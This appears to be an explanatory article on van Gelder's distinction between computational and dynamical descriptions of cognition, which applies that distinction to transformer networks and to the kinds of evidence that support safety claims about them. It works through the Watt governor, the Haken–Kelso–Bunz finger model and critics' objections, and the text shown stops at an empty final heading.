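# Computational and dynamical-systems descriptions of neural networks, and their use in AI safety

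## What are the two ways of describing a neural network?

A neural network, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a computer program whose behaviour depends much more on numbers set by training than on instructions written by a programmer. Because nobody wrote down how the network should arrive at its answers, researchers have to work out a description afterwards, and they can use two kinds. An *algorithmic description* treats the network as moving through discrete states in a finite number of steps, following stated rules, as a pocket calculator does. A *dynamical description* treats it as a set of quantities that change by larger or smaller amounts, as the weather does, so that the distance between two states affects what happens next.

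The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew the contrast between computational and dynamical descriptions in the 1990s for natural cognitive agents, such as people. He took no position on artificial agents, so applying the contrast to trained neural networks extends his idea.

Both descriptions start from the idea of a *system*, which is a set of variables that depend on one another and a rule for how they change. The values of all the variables at one moment make up the system's *state*. In the solar system of classical mechanics, the variables are the positions and momenta of the sun and planets, and the rule is Newton's laws. In a traffic light, the variable is the colour and the rule is a short cycle. The person describing a system chooses its variables. An electrical engineer may treat a laptop as a system of voltages, while its owner treats it as a system of files and windows, and both can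 be right. But whether the chosen variables change according to the proposed rule is a matter of fact.

### Inside a trained network

The basic operation in a neural network is a weighted sum. For example, a unit might multiply its first input by 2 and its second by −1, then add the results. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which many networks then replace with zero. The multipliers are called *weights*, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The result is an *activation*, which the network computes afresh for each input. Units are arranged in *layers*, with the activations of one layer serving as inputs to the next. A complete run from input to output is a *forward pass*. Training consists of many forward passes on example data. After each batch of examples, the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Open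 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing"; the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 of them. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds something to it:

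$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ holds the vectors of all the tokens after layer $\ell$, and $f^{\ell}$ is that layer's computation. A token's vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called its *residual stream*. In each layer, attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, as a weighted average whose weights depend on how well the tokens' vectors match, and then a small network acts on each token separately. Models usually have between 6 and about 100 layers, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Leo AI.

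After the last layer the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score $z_y$. The sampling program turns these scores into probabilities, using a setting $T$ that goes by the name of temperature:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88 at $T=1$, 0.98 at $T=0.5$ and 0.73 at $T=2$. The program draws one token, appends it to the text so far (the *context*) and runs the network again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

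A *recurrent network* keeps one state vector $h$ of fixed size and updates it with the same weights each time a new item arrives, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_{t+1})$, so whatever it retains of the past has to fit into $h$. A transformer applies different weights at each layer, stops after a fixed number of layers, and has the whole context available at every new token, so the information it can use grows with the text. This difference matters when choosing between the two descriptions, because a recurrent network can run indefinitely under one rule, which is the situation dynamical systems theory was built for. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) traces the use of the theory on such networks back to John Hopfield's analysis in 1982, and credits David Sussillo and Omri Barak with using it in 2013 to interpret trained networks.

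### Algorithms and machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. The instructions are mechanical, so following them takes no ingenuity, as with long division.

The simplest kind of machine for carrying out an algorithm is a *finite-state machine*. It has a fixed, finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For example, a machine with two states, EVEN and ODD, can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It starts in EVEN, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. The string 1011 therefore takes it through ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD. The table has only four entries but works for strings of any length. However, the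 machine's only memory is its current state. To check whether a string of any length has as many 0s as 1s, it would need a separate state for every possible surplus of one symbol over the other, and there are infinitely many.

A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, removes that limit by adding an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its program is a function

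$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \rightarrow \Sigma \times \{L, R\} \times Q$$

where $Q$ is the finite set of states and $\Sigma$ the finite set of symbols. Given the current state and the symbol in the square, $\delta$ fixes which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* works through a machine for addition, with the number $n$ written as a row of $n+1$ ones. For 3 + 4 the tape starts with four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the first one, moves right until it reaches the zero and turns that into a one, which leaves an unbroken row of nine. It then goes back to the start of the row, erases one more and halts, leaving eight ones, which stand for 7. Four working states do this for any two numbers.

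Two properties of Turing machines are relevant to neural networks. First, their states are discrete, so any two different tapes differ by at least one whole symbol. Second, the endless tape is an idealisation, since a physical computer can imitate any Turing machine only until its memory fills up.

### States that move

In a dynamical description, the *state space* is the set of all possible states, pictured as a space with distances between them. The state space of a system with two variables is a plane, while that of a language model has thousands of dimensions or more. The sequence of states the system passes through is a *trajectory*.

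A recurrent network with a single unit, a single weight $w$ and no outside input is enough to show most of the remaining vocabulary. Its rule is

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(w\,x_t)$$

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Set $w = 2$ and start at 0.1. The next values are about 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and the sequence levels off near 0.96. That value is a *fixed point*, a state that the rule maps to itself. It is also an *attractor*, because trajectories that start nearby move towards it. Zero is a fixed point as well, but no attractor: a start at exactly zero stays there, and a start at any other value, however close, moves away. Every positive start ends near 0.96 and every negative one near −0.96, so each attractor has its own *basin*, the set of starting points from which the system reaches it. *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* has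 an example from the body. If the muscles of an arm act like a damped spring whose rest position is the target, the arm arrives at the target from many directions and distances, and a knock on the way corrects itself.

Lowering the weight to 0.5 removes the two outer attractors, and every trajectory then shrinks to zero. The change happens at $w = 1$. A qualitative change like this at a critical value of a parameter is called a *bifurcation*. On either side of the critical value, moderate changes to the weight alter the numerical values but not the qualitative behavior.

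The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ measures what becomes of a small difference between two starting points. If the difference is $\delta_0$ at first, then after $n$ steps it is roughly

$$|\delta_n| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda n}$$

as long as it remains small. In the one-unit network with $w = 2$, differences near the attractor at 0.96 shrink to about a sixth at each step, so $\lambda$ is about −1.8. For a positive exponent, take the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", which sends 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.2. Differences double at every step, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a discrepancy of one in a million takes some twenty steps to grow as large as the whole range. A system whose states stay within bounds, never settle into a repeating cycle and separate in this way is *chaotic*. The rule itself involves no chance at all.

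Attractors and Lyapunov exponents strictly describe behavior in the limit of infinite time, but a transformer's forward pass ends after a few dozen steps, so Farid replaces them there with versions that cover a finite number of steps. Researchers also have to choose which trajectory to follow. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes an approach in which the steps are the layers. Jaca, Benedek and Török (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, stay at one layer and follow the newest token's vector from each round of text generation to the next. A model could be stable along one of these trajectories and unstable along the other.

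### Interpretability and safety claims

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a network and why it produces its outputs. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to understand from the start, and others try to identify which parts of an input led to a particular decision. *Mechanistic interpretability*, as Sharkey and colleagues use the term, is the search for the mechanisms by which a network solves a whole class of problems, including cases not in its training data. Their demanding standard for success is that knowing the mechanisms should let a researcher predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

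One way to gain that knowledge is reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a function for each part and then test the proposals. Breaking it into parts is already hard, because single neurons, the most obvious choice of variables, often respond to several unrelated things and so tend to be a poor choice. Sharkey and colleagues describe networks as implementing "neural algorithms", which puts much of the field on the algorithmic side, but their definition doesn't require a mechanism to be an algorithm. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

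A *safety claim* is a statement that a system will not, or is unlikely to, behave harmfully under stated conditions. We distinguish three kinds because different evidence is relevant to each.

An *absence claim* is a claim that the network contains no mechanism for some harmful behaviour. For example, one might claim that a coding assistant has no mechanism for inserting a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Ordinary testing provides weak evidence for this claim, because it would reveal the mechanism only if testers happened to use the phrase. Examining the network's internals could provide stronger evidence, but ruling out a mechanism requires searching the whole network, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes current research as confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

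A *robustness claim* is that small changes of input cannot cause harm. For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a set $A$ of acceptable outputs, it takes the form

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') \in A$$

In words, every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ still gets an acceptable output. For images, the distance might be the total change in brightness across the pixels. For text, the choice of distance is less clear, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit but can reverse an instruction.

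A *long-run claim* is that behaviour stays acceptable over many steps, for instance while a model works unattended on a task for several days. A small chance of failure at each step can become a large one over many steps. If each step independently had a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the chance of a thousand steps without a failure would be about 37%. One way to establish a long-run claim is to find an *invariant set*, a region of state space that the system cannot leave once inside, and show that every state in it is acceptable.

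The choice of description matters because some of these claims concern parts of a mechanism, while others concern distances between inputs or stretches of time. An algorithmic description lists states and rules, which somebody checking an absence claim can go through one by one. It has no built-in measure of distance, so "a small change" means nothing until somebody adds one. A dynamical description includes distances, which robustness claims need, and tools for following a system over a long run. But a region of state space is only a set of numbers, and somebody has to establish separately which regions correspond to harmful behaviour. Either description must also be true of the network in question. A proof that an algorithm never inserts a security hole does not rule one out if the network only approximately follows that algorithm. Similarly, a safety guarantee based on an attractor in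 a simplified model does not carry over to the network if the network lacks that attractor.

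## How did van Gelder separate effective computation from quantitative dynamics?

Van Gelder's 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" takes its main example from the industrial revolution. A steam engine drives machinery through a heavy flywheel, and the machinery has to run at a steady speed. But the load changes whenever somebody starts or stops a machine, and the boiler pressure varies. The throttle valve, which controls how much steam reaches the pistons, therefore needs constant adjustment. Van Gelder compared two devices for doing this, which are called *governors*.

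### Two governors for one engine

The first governor is imaginary, and works the way a programmer might plan it today, by splitting the job into smaller jobs. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, gives the steps, working from a 1992 draft of van Gelder's argument:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure that is needed, calculate the valve adjustment that would produce it, and make the adjustment.
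4. Go back to step 1.

To carry out these steps, the device needs a speedometer, a pressure gauge, parts that calculate, a part that moves the valve, and a controller that runs the steps in order. The parts pass one another *representations*, internal states that stand for something else. For example, the speedometer might send a string of digits that stands for the flywheel's current speed.

The second governor is real and is usually credited to James Watt. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end, and the balls swing further outwards and upwards as the spindle turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so the valve closes as the arms rise and opens as they fall. If the engine speeds up, the arms rise, less steam gets through, and the engine slows down again.

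The following equation describes the arms:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, $n$ is a constant for the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms, and $r$ is the friction in the hinges. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is gravity, which pulls the arms down, and the third is friction. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging up and down.

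To find where they do settle at a steady engine speed, set the velocity and the acceleration of the angle to zero. The first two terms then have to cancel, which gives $\cos\theta = g/(l\,(n\omega)^2)$. For arms half a metre long, the angle comes to about 44° when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute and about 54° when it makes 55. (Below about 42 turns a minute there is no such angle, and the arms hang straight down.)

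The equation treats $\omega$ as a fixed number, but it varies in a working engine. In a second equation, which van Gelder gave only in outline, the change in engine speed depends on the throttle setting, which depends on $\theta$. So the engine's speed affects how the arms move, and the position of the arms affects how the engine's speed changes. Van Gelder called this direct, two-way dependence *coupling*.

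Both governors solve the same problem, which can be described in the vocabulary of the first as correcting the difference between a desired speed and an actual speed. Van Gelder argued that this description doesn't explain how a particular device arrives at the correction. Most cognitive scientists assumed that intelligent behaviour must come from something like the first governor. Van Gelder offered Watt's governor as an example of a second way to perform a task, which this assumption had left out, but he didn't claim that the governor thinks.

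Wheeler counts five differences between the algorithmic governor and Watt's governor. The algorithmic governor uses representations, divides into parts that each do a subtask and report to other parts, and repeats a cycle of measuring, calculating and acting. It also has a different relation to time, and it is naturally specified by a list of instructions, whereas Watt's governor calls for differential equations. Only representation and time need separate consideration. Wheeler points out that the claims about parts and calculation follow from the claim about representations, given how van Gelder used the words, and that a defender of computation can accept the claim about equations if the others hold.

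An algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not how long they take, so an engineer building the computational governor would have to check separately that each cycle finished before the engine's speed had drifted too far. Watt's governor has no such cycle, because its arms move continuously at a rate that depends on the engine's speed at that moment.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, even though the arms stand higher when the engine runs faster. He gave two reasons. First, the angle is a cause of the engine's speed as well as an effect of it, so the relation is more complicated than one thing standing for another. Second, angle and speed match only when the whole system is in equilibrium, and the governor is needed precisely when it is not. Suppose a worker disconnects a machine and the spindle jumps from 50 to 55 turns a minute. The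 arms start to rise, but for a moment they are still near 44°, the angle that goes with 50 turns.

Neither reply seems conclusive. The metal strip in an old thermostat both responds to the temperature of a room and controls it, and it lags behind a sudden change, but most people would still say that it registers the temperature. The claim that Watt's governor doesn't work through separate stages of measuring and calculating is stronger, because it holds whatever we call the arm angle. Wheeler considers two objections to this claim, and neither refutes it. The first is that van Gelder made the algorithmic governor needlessly complicated, but a simpler version would still measure first and calculate afterwards. The second is that Watt's governor is equivalent to a look-up table, which lists a valve setting for every speed, but a device that uses a table has to measure the speed, then find the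 entry, then act on it.

In a looser sense of "compute", Watt's governor does compute, since it turns engine speeds into valve positions. Van Gelder accepted this but said he was arguing against a different sense, which he therefore needed to explain.

### Four conditions on a digital computer

*What else could it be?* (2010), a psychology blog post summarising the 1995 paper, describes van Gelder as clearly picking the dynamical side. In a longer 1998 article, he made the more modest claim that the dynamical view was a serious alternative that only further research could confirm or refute. He also defined both computational and dynamical systems.

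In the broadest sense, any process that systematically turns questions into answers is a computation, so a falling stone computes how long it takes to reach the ground. Computation theorists also require the process to be *effective*, meaning that it produces its result through a finite number of basic operations specified by an algorithm. For van Gelder, a digital computer is a system that carries out effective computation over representations. He took this account mostly from the philosopher John Haugeland and divided it into four conditions.

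The variables must be digital, meaning that each has a set of separate values and the system takes on one of them positively and reliably. In a memory chip, for instance, any voltage below 1 volt might count as a 0 and any voltage above 2 volts as a 1. Cells at 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts would then be in the same digital state, since both count as a 1.

Time must be a discrete order. We count only the periods in which the system occupies one of its digital states and ignore the brief transitions between them. We can number these periods, but the numbers only record their order.

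There must also be an algorithm, a finite recipe that determines each change of state from the digital properties of the current state alone. For a physical system, van Gelder added that the states must change as they do because they have those properties. Without this requirement, the condition would be far too easy to meet. For example, someone could pair the positions of Mars on successive nights with the successive lines of a long division, even though the digits have nothing to do with why Mars moves.

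The last condition is an interpretation under which the system's states and behaviour correspond systematically to some subject matter and make sense in light of it. In the Turing machine for addition described earlier, rows of ones correspond to numbers, and the row left at the end corresponds to their sum. Van Gelder conceded that "making sense" means showing an order that seems reasonable to people, so whether something is a digital computer depends partly on us.

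### Three grades of quantitative system

Dynamical systems were harder to define, because mathematicians and scientists use the term in many ways. The narrowest definition covers only bodies moving under forces, and the widest covers anything that changes over time. Under the widest definition, every digital computer is a dynamical system, so the term no longer distinguishes dynamical systems from computers. Van Gelder proposed that, for cognitive science, a dynamical system is a *quantitative* one, meaning that there are distances between its states, or between moments in time, and its behaviour depends systematically on those distances.

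"Distance" has its mathematical meaning here. A *metric* $d$ gives every pair of states a number that is never negative. The distance from a state to itself is zero, the distance from $x$ to $y$ is the same as from $y$ to $x$, and a detour is never a short cut:

$$d(x,y) \le d(x,z) + d(z,y)$$

Van Gelder distinguished three grades of quantitativeness, each more demanding than the one before.

A system is *quantitative in state* if its behaviour depends on distances between states. In the one-unit network $x_{t+1} = \tanh(w\,x_t)$, for example, starting values of 0.10 and 0.11 lead to similar next values because they are close together. The rule depends on the order of the steps but not on how long each one takes. The example also shows that a quantitative system need not be continuous. Van Gelder's definition doesn't mention continuity, and he counted some discrete-step models as dynamical.

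In the next grade, state and time are both quantitative, and the amount of change in state depends on how much time has passed. For example, a cup of coffee cools quickly while it is much hotter than the room and slowly when it is near room temperature. The rule for its cooling gives a rate, in degrees per minute, for each temperature. Such rules are usually first-order differential equations.

The most demanding grade is *rate dependence*, where the way a rate changes depends on the current rates. The arms of Watt's governor are rate dependent because, at 44°, rising arms will move differently from falling ones. Van Gelder's own example was the solar system, where a planet's future path depends on its current speed as well as its position.

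A Turing machine normally has none of these properties. Its behaviour depends on which symbol is in a square, and there is no notion of distance between symbols. If we replace every 1 on the addition machine's tape with a star and every 0 with a comma, and change the instruction table to match, the machine adds exactly as it did before. But if we replaced the governor's angles with arbitrary names, we could no longer take the sine of an angle or say that one angle lies between two others, and the equation would be useless. Van Gelder made the same point about time. We label the steps of a Turing machine with whole numbers, but any sufficiently long ordered list would work as well, and he suggested the names in the New York City telephone directory.

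One can always define some distance between tape symbols, for example by declaring any two different symbols to be one unit apart, but van Gelder answered that such distances have no systematic relation to what the machine does. Measured this way, a Turing machine seems to jump erratically around its state space, and its behaviour looks orderly only when we consider the form of the symbols. He later added that we must be able to specify the metric without first knowing how the system behaves.

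The two definitions pick out different properties, but van Gelder allowed that one system could have both. He compared this to oranges, which can be Valencias, expensive, or occasionally both. He denied that the overlap matters much, and expected it only in coincidental, contrived or trivial cases.

### Why the finger model needs distances

Van Gelder's most detailed example of a quantitative explanation is about people wagging their index fingers. At a slow pace, people can comfortably do this in two ways. *In-phase* movement means both fingers move inwards together and then outwards together. In *antiphase* movement, the fingers stay parallel, like a pair of windscreen wipers. People who start in antiphase and gradually speed up tend to switch abruptly to in-phase movement without deciding to. People who start in-phase stay in-phase as they speed up.

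Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, gave a mathematical account of the switch. *Movement coordination* (2009), an encyclopedia chapter, describes their model as the best known in the study of human movement and probably the most thoroughly tested. It has a single variable, the relative phase $\phi$, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In-phase movement is $\phi = 0$ and antiphase movement is $\phi = \pi$, or half a cycle. The rule is

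$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. The ratio $b/a$ goes down as the fingers go faster.

Both patterns are fixed points, because the right-hand side is zero at $\phi = 0$ and at $\phi = \pi$. To find out whether antiphase movement is stable, suppose that the fingers are slightly off it, at $\phi = \pi + \varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, $\sin(\pi + \varepsilon)$ is about $-\varepsilon$ and $\sin(2\pi + 2\varepsilon)$ is about $2\varepsilon$, so

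$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\varepsilon$$

If $4b$ is larger than $a$, the bracket is negative and the deviation shrinks; if it is smaller, the deviation grows. Antiphase movement is therefore stable only while $b/a$ is above 0.25. The same calculation around $\phi = 0$ gives $d\varepsilon/dt \approx -(a+4b)\,\varepsilon$, so the deviation always shrinks and the in-phase pattern is stable at any speed.

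The model has more to offer than a threshold. While $b/a$ is above 0.25 there are two further fixed points, where $\cos\phi = -a/4b$, and they mark the edges of the antiphase basin. With $a = 1$, the figures are as follows:

| $b/a$ | A small deviation from antiphase | Distance from antiphase to the edge of its basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | halves in 0.23 time units | 76° |
| 0.50 | halves in 0.69 time units | 60° |
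| 0.30 | halves in 3.5 time units | 34° |
| 0.20 | doubles in 3.5 time units | no basin |

As the pace rises, the fingers take longer to recover from a small disturbance, and a smaller disturbance is enough to push them out of the antiphase basin. Real fingers are never perfectly steady, so their relative phase should start to wander noticeably before the switch. In the model, slowing down does not by itself undo the switch. It restores the antiphase attractor, but fingers already at $\phi = 0$ stay there because that is also an attractor.

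The explanation needs distances because, in the equation, the slower recovery, growing unsteadiness and failure to switch back all follow from how far the fingers are from a pattern and how fast that distance shrinks. An algorithm could reproduce the switch with a single rule such as "above 2 cycles per second, change to in-phase", but that rule would give no reason to expect the other three effects, and a programmer would have to add each one separately.

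Recent evidence broadly supports the model but complicates its switching threshold. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, asked people to follow a metronome that sped up from 1 to 3 beats per second. When told not to resist a change in the pattern, five of the eight participants whose data they analysed switched from antiphase to in-phase, at rates between 1.5 and 2.25 beats per second. The other three never switched. When told to maintain the antiphase pattern, three of the five who had switched avoided switching and the other two switched later, but their relative phase fluctuated more at high speeds.

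To account for this, Dechaux and colleagues add a term of strength $c$ to the model for the intention to hold on, which changes the bracket in the stability calculation to $a - 4b - c$. A large enough $c$ keeps antiphase movement stable at speeds where it would otherwise collapse. But a large $c$ alone should also make the movement steadier, and the participants became less steady, so the researchers conclude that holding on must also increase the random noise in the movement. This result is tentative because there were only eight participants, and all of them did the "let go" trials first. The researchers fixed the order because people in preliminary tests who began by holding on found it very hard to let go afterwards. They represent the verbal instruction as a quantity that reshapes the basins, without a step-by-step program for the fingers.

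### What the dynamical hypothesis claims

Van Gelder left specialists to decide whether the finger model is correct. His own claim was more general, and he divided it into two parts.

The *nature hypothesis* is that for every kind of cognitive performance, such as choosing between two options or coordinating two limbs, the agent contains some quantitative system whose behaviour is that performance. The *knowledge hypothesis* is that cognitive scientists can and should understand cognition by building dynamical models and using the mathematics of dynamical systems. The nature hypothesis could be true even if the knowledge hypothesis were false, because people might be dynamical systems too complex for scientists ever to model usefully. Still, van Gelder thought that success with the knowledge hypothesis would be the best evidence for the nature hypothesis.

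Adopting the knowledge hypothesis also changes the questions people ask about a state. Those who take the computational view ask what the state is made of, in the way that a sentence is made of words, while those who take the dynamical view ask where it is, for example which basin it lies in and how close it is to the basin's edge.

The nature hypothesis would be trivial without a restriction on the level of description, because everything is a dynamical system at some level. Even a laptop is one, since its voltages follow the laws of electricity. So van Gelder required the quantitative system to be at the "highest relevant level of causal organization", meaning the highest level at which we can still causally explain the performance in question. For the fingers, that level is relative phase, well above the firing of individual neurons. The right level depends on what we want to explain.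 In reply to a critic, he said that the highest level is the tectonic plate for geographic phenomena and the molecule for photosynthesis.

Van Gelder used two relations to connect levels of description. An object *instantiates* a system when the system's variables are features of that object. One system *implements* another when the variables of the higher one are built up from the variables of the lower one. His example was a Macintosh working out his taxes. The machine instantiates a very complicated electrical system, which is dynamical. That system implements a digital computer, whose variables, such as stored digits, are each built up from many voltages. The digits and the program explain why a particular figure appears under "tax due", so at the highest relevant level the Macintosh is doing digital computation, even though it also "is" a dynamical system at a lower level.

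A single object can also instantiate many systems at once. Besides the finger model, van Gelder discussed a model of decision-making by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Jim Townsend, in which a preference for each option rises and falls until one crosses a threshold. The same person could instantiate both systems, and the two models don't compete. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require a single equation that describes the whole mind.

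### Computational and computable

Scientists study dynamical models by running them on digital computers. One could therefore object that if a computer can calculate what the fingers will do, the fingers are a kind of computer.

Van Gelder replied that this confuses *computational* with *computable*. A computational system does the computing, while a computable function governs the behaviour of a computable one. The solar system of classical mechanics is computable, since a program can calculate the planets' positions as accurately as we like, but the planets don't follow a program. He thought that most, and perhaps all, dynamical systems that matter to cognitive science are computable too, but this doesn't make them digital computers.

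The two approaches use computers differently. A researcher who thinks that people do mental arithmetic by following an algorithm can write the algorithm as a program, and the running program is then a model of the person, because both are supposed to go through the same steps. For a researcher who simulates the finger equation, the equation is the model, and the computer is a tool for working out its consequences. The program breaks time into tiny steps and does arithmetic at each one, but nobody supposes that the fingers do the same.

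Computation in the broad sense is any systematic way of getting from a question to an answer, so a dynamical system can compute without being a digital computer. Van Gelder cited Hava Siegelmann's work on the computational powers of recurrent neural networks, and mathematicians have proved that certain idealised dynamical systems can compute functions that no Turing machine can. He knew of no cognitive scientist who had tried to put such powers to practical use. He objected only to the idea that cognition is *effective* computation, which uses digital states and an algorithm.

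Although the hypothesis covers only natural cognitive agents, neural networks appear in van Gelder's article, mostly as models of human thinking. He noted that an individual unit in such a model may not correspond to anything in the person. It may matter only because it helps support an attractor that corresponds to something in the person, such as the state of having recognised a face.

The definitions don't mention biology, so anyone can ask whether a trained network satisfies them. Van Gelder's arguments for the hypothesis apply less well to neural networks. One was that natural cognition happens in real time and often depends on good timing, whereas a language model assigns the same probabilities to the next token whether its chip takes a millisecond or a minute over each layer. Another was that a dynamical account of thought would fit easily with a dynamical brain, body and environment.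 A language model runs on digital hardware, so similar reasoning would, if anything, favour a computational account of it. The argument that applies best is that no engineer builds or maintains the complex structure of a natural agent, and van Gelder thought dynamics offered the best mathematics for explaining how such structure arises by itself. The mechanisms that training produces in a neural network also arise largely without an engineer building them.

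## Does the distinction survive its critics?

Van Gelder's 1998 article appeared with thirty short commentaries and his reply. Most commentators had some sympathy for his project, but several argued that digital computers also count as dynamical systems under his definitions. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a neural network by calling it "dynamical".

### Are computers quantitative too?

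The computer scientist Randall Beer objected that digital computers work on integers, which are quantities with distances between them. Van Gelder replied that Beer had confused the numbers a computer works on with the states it is in. The variables of a Turing machine are its internal state, the position of its head and the symbols on its tape. If the symbols are decimal digits, the consecutive numbers 199 and 200 differ in all three digits, while 199 and 299, which are a hundred apart, differ in only one. Van Gelder seems right on this point, because the machine responds to the digits, so the closeness of two numbers is a poor guide to what it will do.

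The psychologists Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn objected that a Turing machine counts as quantitative if the distance between two of its states is defined as the smallest number of steps that takes the machine from one to the other. Each step then moves the machine to a state one unit away, so its behaviour depends systematically on distance.

This measure doesn't always satisfy the axioms of a metric, as van Gelder suspected but didn't check. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green takes one step to get from red to green but two to get from green to red, so the symmetry axiom fails. Some pairs of states have no distance at all. In the addition machine described earlier, the starting tapes for 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 lead to the same final tape, but neither starting tape ever leads to the other. Chater and Hahn knew that machine steps run one way, and answered that a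 dynamical system can't reverse time either. That is true, but the distance between two angles of the governor's arms, such as 44° and 54°, is the same in both directions, whichever way the arms are moving.

The fault is easy to repair by letting a path follow the machine's steps backwards as well as forwards. The step count is then symmetric, and it satisfies the other axioms too for any states that such a path connects. So van Gelder needed his other reply, that nobody can work out these distances without already knowing how the machine behaves. Any system that changes in steps will move to a neighbouring state if "neighbouring" means "one step away". By contrast, a researcher can measure the relative phase of two fingers in degrees before knowing anything about how it changes. In what he called a minor correction, van Gelder therefore amended his definition to require an *independent metric*,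 a measure of distance that we can specify without first knowing how the system behaves.

The correction excludes step-counting, but it doesn't exclude Turing machines. Take two copies of the same machine in the same internal state, line up their tapes at the heads, and count the squares from the head to the nearest symbol on which the tapes disagree. If that number is $n$, let the distance between the copies be

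$$d = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

and let it be 1 if their internal states differ. This satisfies all the axioms, and we can calculate it without looking at the instruction table. It also has a systematic relation to behaviour. If the nearest disagreement is ten squares away, the two copies must do exactly the same thing for at least ten steps, because neither head can reach it sooner.

However, we can't use this distance to predict what the copies will do. The ten-step guarantee is the same for a machine that adds and a machine that plays chess, and to predict either we need its instruction table, which doesn't refer to distances. In the finger model, the rule itself is about distance. Van Gelder's original definition already required a quantitative system to have a rule that *compactly* specifies how its changes depend on distance. He needed that condition as well as the independent metric. Gregory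 Mulhauser, another commentator, warned that compactness is a tricky notion, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of a thing. But we can compare the lengths of two proposed rules without knowing whether a shorter one exists.

Chater and Hahn also pointed out that computer scientists care a great deal about time, since they judge algorithms by the number of steps they need. But a step has no fixed duration. A sorting program takes the same number of steps on a slow chip as on a fast one, whereas the amount a cup of coffee cools depends on how many minutes have passed. Their objection to rate dependence was that anyone can create it by adding rates to the list of variables, but adding a variable doesn't make a system's behaviour depend on it. The coffee's rate of cooling follows from its temperature, so listing the rate separately adds no information. Listing a planet's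 speed does add information, because its speed doesn't follow from its position.

### One process with two exact descriptions

Beer asked the harder question of how anyone could tell whether a system jumps around its state space because it is chaotic or because it follows formal rules about symbols. Van Gelder answered that this is a difficulty about what we can know. The two kinds of system still differ, just as a forged banknote differs from a real one in where it was made, even if they look identical.

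The analogy fails for the chaotic rule mentioned earlier, "double the number and drop the whole part". In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crossed the point. For example, 0.3 is 0.010011… in binary, and the rule turns it into 0.10011…, which is 0.6. So the rule is both arithmetic on a quantity and an operation on a row of symbols, "delete the first one". Both descriptions are exact and about equally short. Two numbers that agree in their first twenty binary digits are less than a millionth apart, and the disagreement takes twenty steps to reach the front of the row.

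This process fits both the computational and the dynamical description, so the two aren't mutually exclusive. Van Gelder expected such overlaps to be trivial or contrived, and said that translations between continuous systems and strings of symbols merely show that complicated mappings exist. But the mapping here is binary notation, which isn't complicated. He could still have said that a single number and an endless row of digits are different sets of variables, and therefore different systems, and that no physical device can reliably store an endless row. That defence seems fair, but it means that a process is computational or dynamical only *as described by certain variables*, and the other label may apply when different variables are used.

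The physicist James Crutchfield went further and denied that there is any dichotomy. His approach, which he calls computational mechanics, examines how much information about its past a dynamical system stores in its current state, and how the system uses that information to produce its future. Van Gelder replied that this work had yet to yield testable models of particular mental abilities. His reply concerns how useful the approach was in 1998 and doesn't address Crutchfield's claim that one system can support both kinds of analysis.

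### Discrete steps are not enough

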